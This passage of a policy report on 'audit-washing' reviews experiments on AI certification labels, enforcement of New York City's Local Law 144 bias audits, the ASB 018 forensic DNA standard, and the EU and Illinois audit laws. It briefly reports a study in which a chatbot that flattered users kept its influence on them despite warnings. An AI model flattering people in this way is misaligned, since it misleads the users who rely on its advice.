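For audit-washing to work, a weak audit must also lead people to trust the company more. Several experiments have tested whether certification labels, which indicate that a system has met certain criteria, increase trust.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 Swiss adults. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real Swiss label, which companies earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had received it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without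 seeing a label, so some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

Of the same people, 81 per cent preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns. In separate interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues heard calls for auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certify. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

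de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments that did include comparison groups. The largest involved 846 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, who read about fictional systems for tasks such as screening job applications or suggesting songs. Some learned that a specialist foundation had awarded the system a label after experts checked it. They rated its competence at 5.1 out of 7 on average, against 4.3 among people who read that it had no label. They were also more willing to use it. The difference was about the same for high and low stakes. Telling the comparison group outright that a system had no label may have lowered its ratings, so the experiment could exaggerate what a label adds.

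Another of the three experiments, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. More worryingly, the longer label raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the plain one did, although it contained no test results. The effects in this experiment were about twice as large as in the first, which used a similar sample and the same plain label, so their exact size is uncertain.

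Labels may also put pressure on companies without them. In the largest experiment, people who had just seen a labelled system rated the next, unlabelled system as slightly less competent than other participants did, and were less willing to use it. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to get a label even if it expected to learn nothing from the audit.

Not every study found that labels increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research on other labels and reports that seals on shopping websites increased trust, while another study found no effect, perhaps because participants did not know what the label meant.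 An unknown auditor's approval may therefore do little to increase trust, and a company that wants to mislead people would do better to hire a respected auditor.

All of these results concern what people say, which may differ from what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings instead of reassurances. 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. The more explicit warnings slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. An audit label could likewise raise people's ratings of a system without changing how they use it.

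The most direct test of audit-washing would compare a label backed by a thorough audit with one backed by a poor audit, but neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues did this. Both groups also studied members of the public, whereas HireVue and pymetrics sell to employers. An employer can ask for the full report and hire someone who understands it, but may have little reason to do so if the label mainly serves to reassure applicants or a court.

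## What records show about audits under laws and standards

Nearly all of the survey's respondents supported requiring audits by law, and New York City does this for tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

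### What Local Law 144 requires

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The duty to meet these conditions falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the company that sells it.

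The employer must hire an independent auditor, an expert with no financial stake in the company or the result. Because the employer chooses and pays the auditor, this is a second-party audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

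The law sets no passing score. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has met its duty to the city, although that is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Wright and colleagues explain that publishing the results was meant to let job seekers avoid unfair tools and push employers towards fairer ones. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a more direct approach in Illinois, where a law in force since January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory.

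Even an accurate impact ratio can mislead, because the city's rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Here are two invented employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each employer selects one sex at half the rate of the other, but the two gaps cancel out when the data are pooled, so both employers could publish the perfect pooled figure. The rules allow an employer to rely on pooled data if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can help when one employer has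 too few applicants for a reliable figure, but the result describes the tool's average effect, which may be very different from its effect at that employer.

### Audits that are missing

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might spend. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings, wrote to the employers, and counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

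The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

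Several audit providers said some employers had commissioned an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. They were among the 16 experts and practitioners whom Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Auditing Work*, a companion study. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8. Yet Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among the 386 in the published audits.

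The researchers suspect that employers withhold bad audit results. A low published ratio could lead to a federal investigation or a lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. One employer removed an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

A larger collection of audits complicates this explanation. Gerchick and colleagues, who include researchers at the ACLU, gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Low ratios may still be rare overall, since an audit can contain many ratios. But employers and vendors did publish many unflattering numbers, though they may have withheld worse ones.

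The same researchers found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. They also found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year if the employer keeps using the tool.

An employer that posts no audit may be acting lawfully or evading the law, but it isn't audit-washing, because it gains no credibility from an audit. Missing audits can still make audit-washing worse, because if the worst results stay private, the published ones make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

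### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline advised one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

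The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the difference in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company may have had several, so the finding does not mean 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

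All 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled, so the department checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and could not have caught any that had skipped the audit. The reviewers also checked the quality of the audits only superficially and reported almost no problems, which is the same flaw that critics find in weak audits. They did not use the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

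The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised stronger reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely conducted them.

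Enforcement may soon change. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described an agency with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. These changes suggest that the city could enforce the law better, but they don't show that employers have begun to publish better audits.

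### Audits that reassure too much

Some published audits fit the charge of audit-washing. Gerchick and colleagues cite a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". They could not find in the public version how many applicants were in each group or whether demographic data were missing. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any measure.

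In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor left applicants who had not given their race or sex out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to about 1.27.

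Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Both figures show that a reassuring ratio can depend heavily on people the auditor did not count, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

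Using test data can make an audit even less informative. The rules allow it when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. At least one audit relied on fake applicant scores from a random number generator. Such scores tend to be about equal for every group, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

Audits of real applicants can also measure the wrong thing. Equal shares of men and women might score above the median, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth could still interview mostly men. Auditors are allowed to leave out data from particular periods as long as they disclose the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor, or a future standard-setter, decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret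 it.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seem to share results from the same underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found such duplicates. Pooled data would be a legitimate explanation, but a job applicant at JetBlue could not tell whether the figures described JetBlue's hiring.

The city's rules allowed most of these weaknesses. Local Law 144 therefore let companies advertise a legally recognised "bias audit" that did not have to test thoroughly for bias. Some early press reports added to the confusion by saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required.

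### A DNA standard that asks for more

Local Law 144 defines an audit too narrowly, as O'Neil feared lawmakers would. The forensic standard ASB 018 has the opposite problem, with broad aims but loose wording. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published it in 2020 for software that analyses DNA mixtures. Jin and colleagues examined it in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*.

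The software compares two explanations of a DNA sample from a crime scene, for example that the suspect and two strangers left it, or that three strangers did. It reports a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one explanation than the other. A laboratory must carry out its own validation study before using the software in criminal cases, and Jin and colleagues treat this study as an audit. Under ASB 018, the study is meant to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably.

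Courts rely on these studies. In one federal case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results. In two others, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. A defendant can therefore lose an important ground for challenging results if the laboratory never sets such limits.

Jin and colleagues found five public validation reports from laboratories, two in New York City and one each in Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They listed everything that the standard ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" do, and searched each report for any passage that could count as doing it. All five reports could be read as compliant, but they fell short when the researchers compared them with the standard's stated aims. None used the software's errors to restrict the kinds of DNA sample it could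 analyse.

ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, but a laboratory can address accuracy by reporting a test of it without saying how accurate the software must be. Maryland's laboratory reported false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The laboratory had not said beforehand what rate it would accept, so no result could clearly have counted as a failure.

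The standard also requires laboratories to "consider" what happens when an analyst overestimates or underestimates the number of contributors to a sample. A laboratory can do this by entering a wrong number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. It does not have to measure how often a wrong number leads the software to implicate an innocent person or miss a real contributor.

Analysts in real cases do not know the true number of contributors and have to estimate it. The laboratories in Palm Beach County and Maryland gave the software the true number when they tested how well it told contributors from non-contributors, so their tests left out the mistakes people often make in estimating it. New York's 2021 report used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of its false negatives occurred in mixtures with underestimates. A laboratory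 that tests with the true number may measure the software correctly but will probably overstate how reliable the software and analyst are together.

ASB 018 is also vague about who should test the software. It assumes that laboratories will do so themselves, but does not clearly prohibit developers from taking part. A memo in Colorado's report indicates that the developer had submitted the summary and data files, and the developer's copyright notice on one of New York's reports suggests that it was involved there too.

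The study has important limits. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading wherever the standard was ambiguous, so they established what its wording allows but not what an accrediting body would accept. All five reports concern one product, STRmix, which 91 American laboratories use. Similarities between the reports may come partly from a template that STRmix's developer supplies. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence.

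Three of the reports were also older than the standard, and only Maryland's contained a claim of compliance with it. The study therefore can't show that ASB 018 caused weak audits, but it suggests that laboratories could have changed little and still claimed compliance. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, set minimum tests, and describe the intermediate steps, such as stating which samples a laboratory intends to analyse. None of these changes would require every laboratory to use the same threshold.

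### What newer laws fix

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with several of the problems seen in New York. The European Commission designates the platforms that need a yearly audit, so outsiders know which reports to expect. Article 37 requires platforms to give auditors access to relevant data and premises, and requires auditors to give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. This partly answers the complaint of auditors in the 2022 survey that clients made no commitment to fix problems. Platforms must also publish the audit report, although they may remove confidential information.

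The Act's independence rules are stricter than New York's, although the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. A firm cannot audit a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Some of Jin and colleagues' criticism of ASB 018 also applies to the Act. It requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, but Terzis and colleagues pointed out that the platform initially sets the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor could find that a platform had complied even though no one had decided how much harm would be too much.

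From 2028, an Illinois law known as SB 315 will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo annual audits. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's willingness to take part. A legal duty removes that weakness, but it does not give auditors the settled methods that METR's reviewers lacked. If auditors can check only whether a developer has followed its own safety policies, the audits will have the same weakness as Google's privacy assessments.
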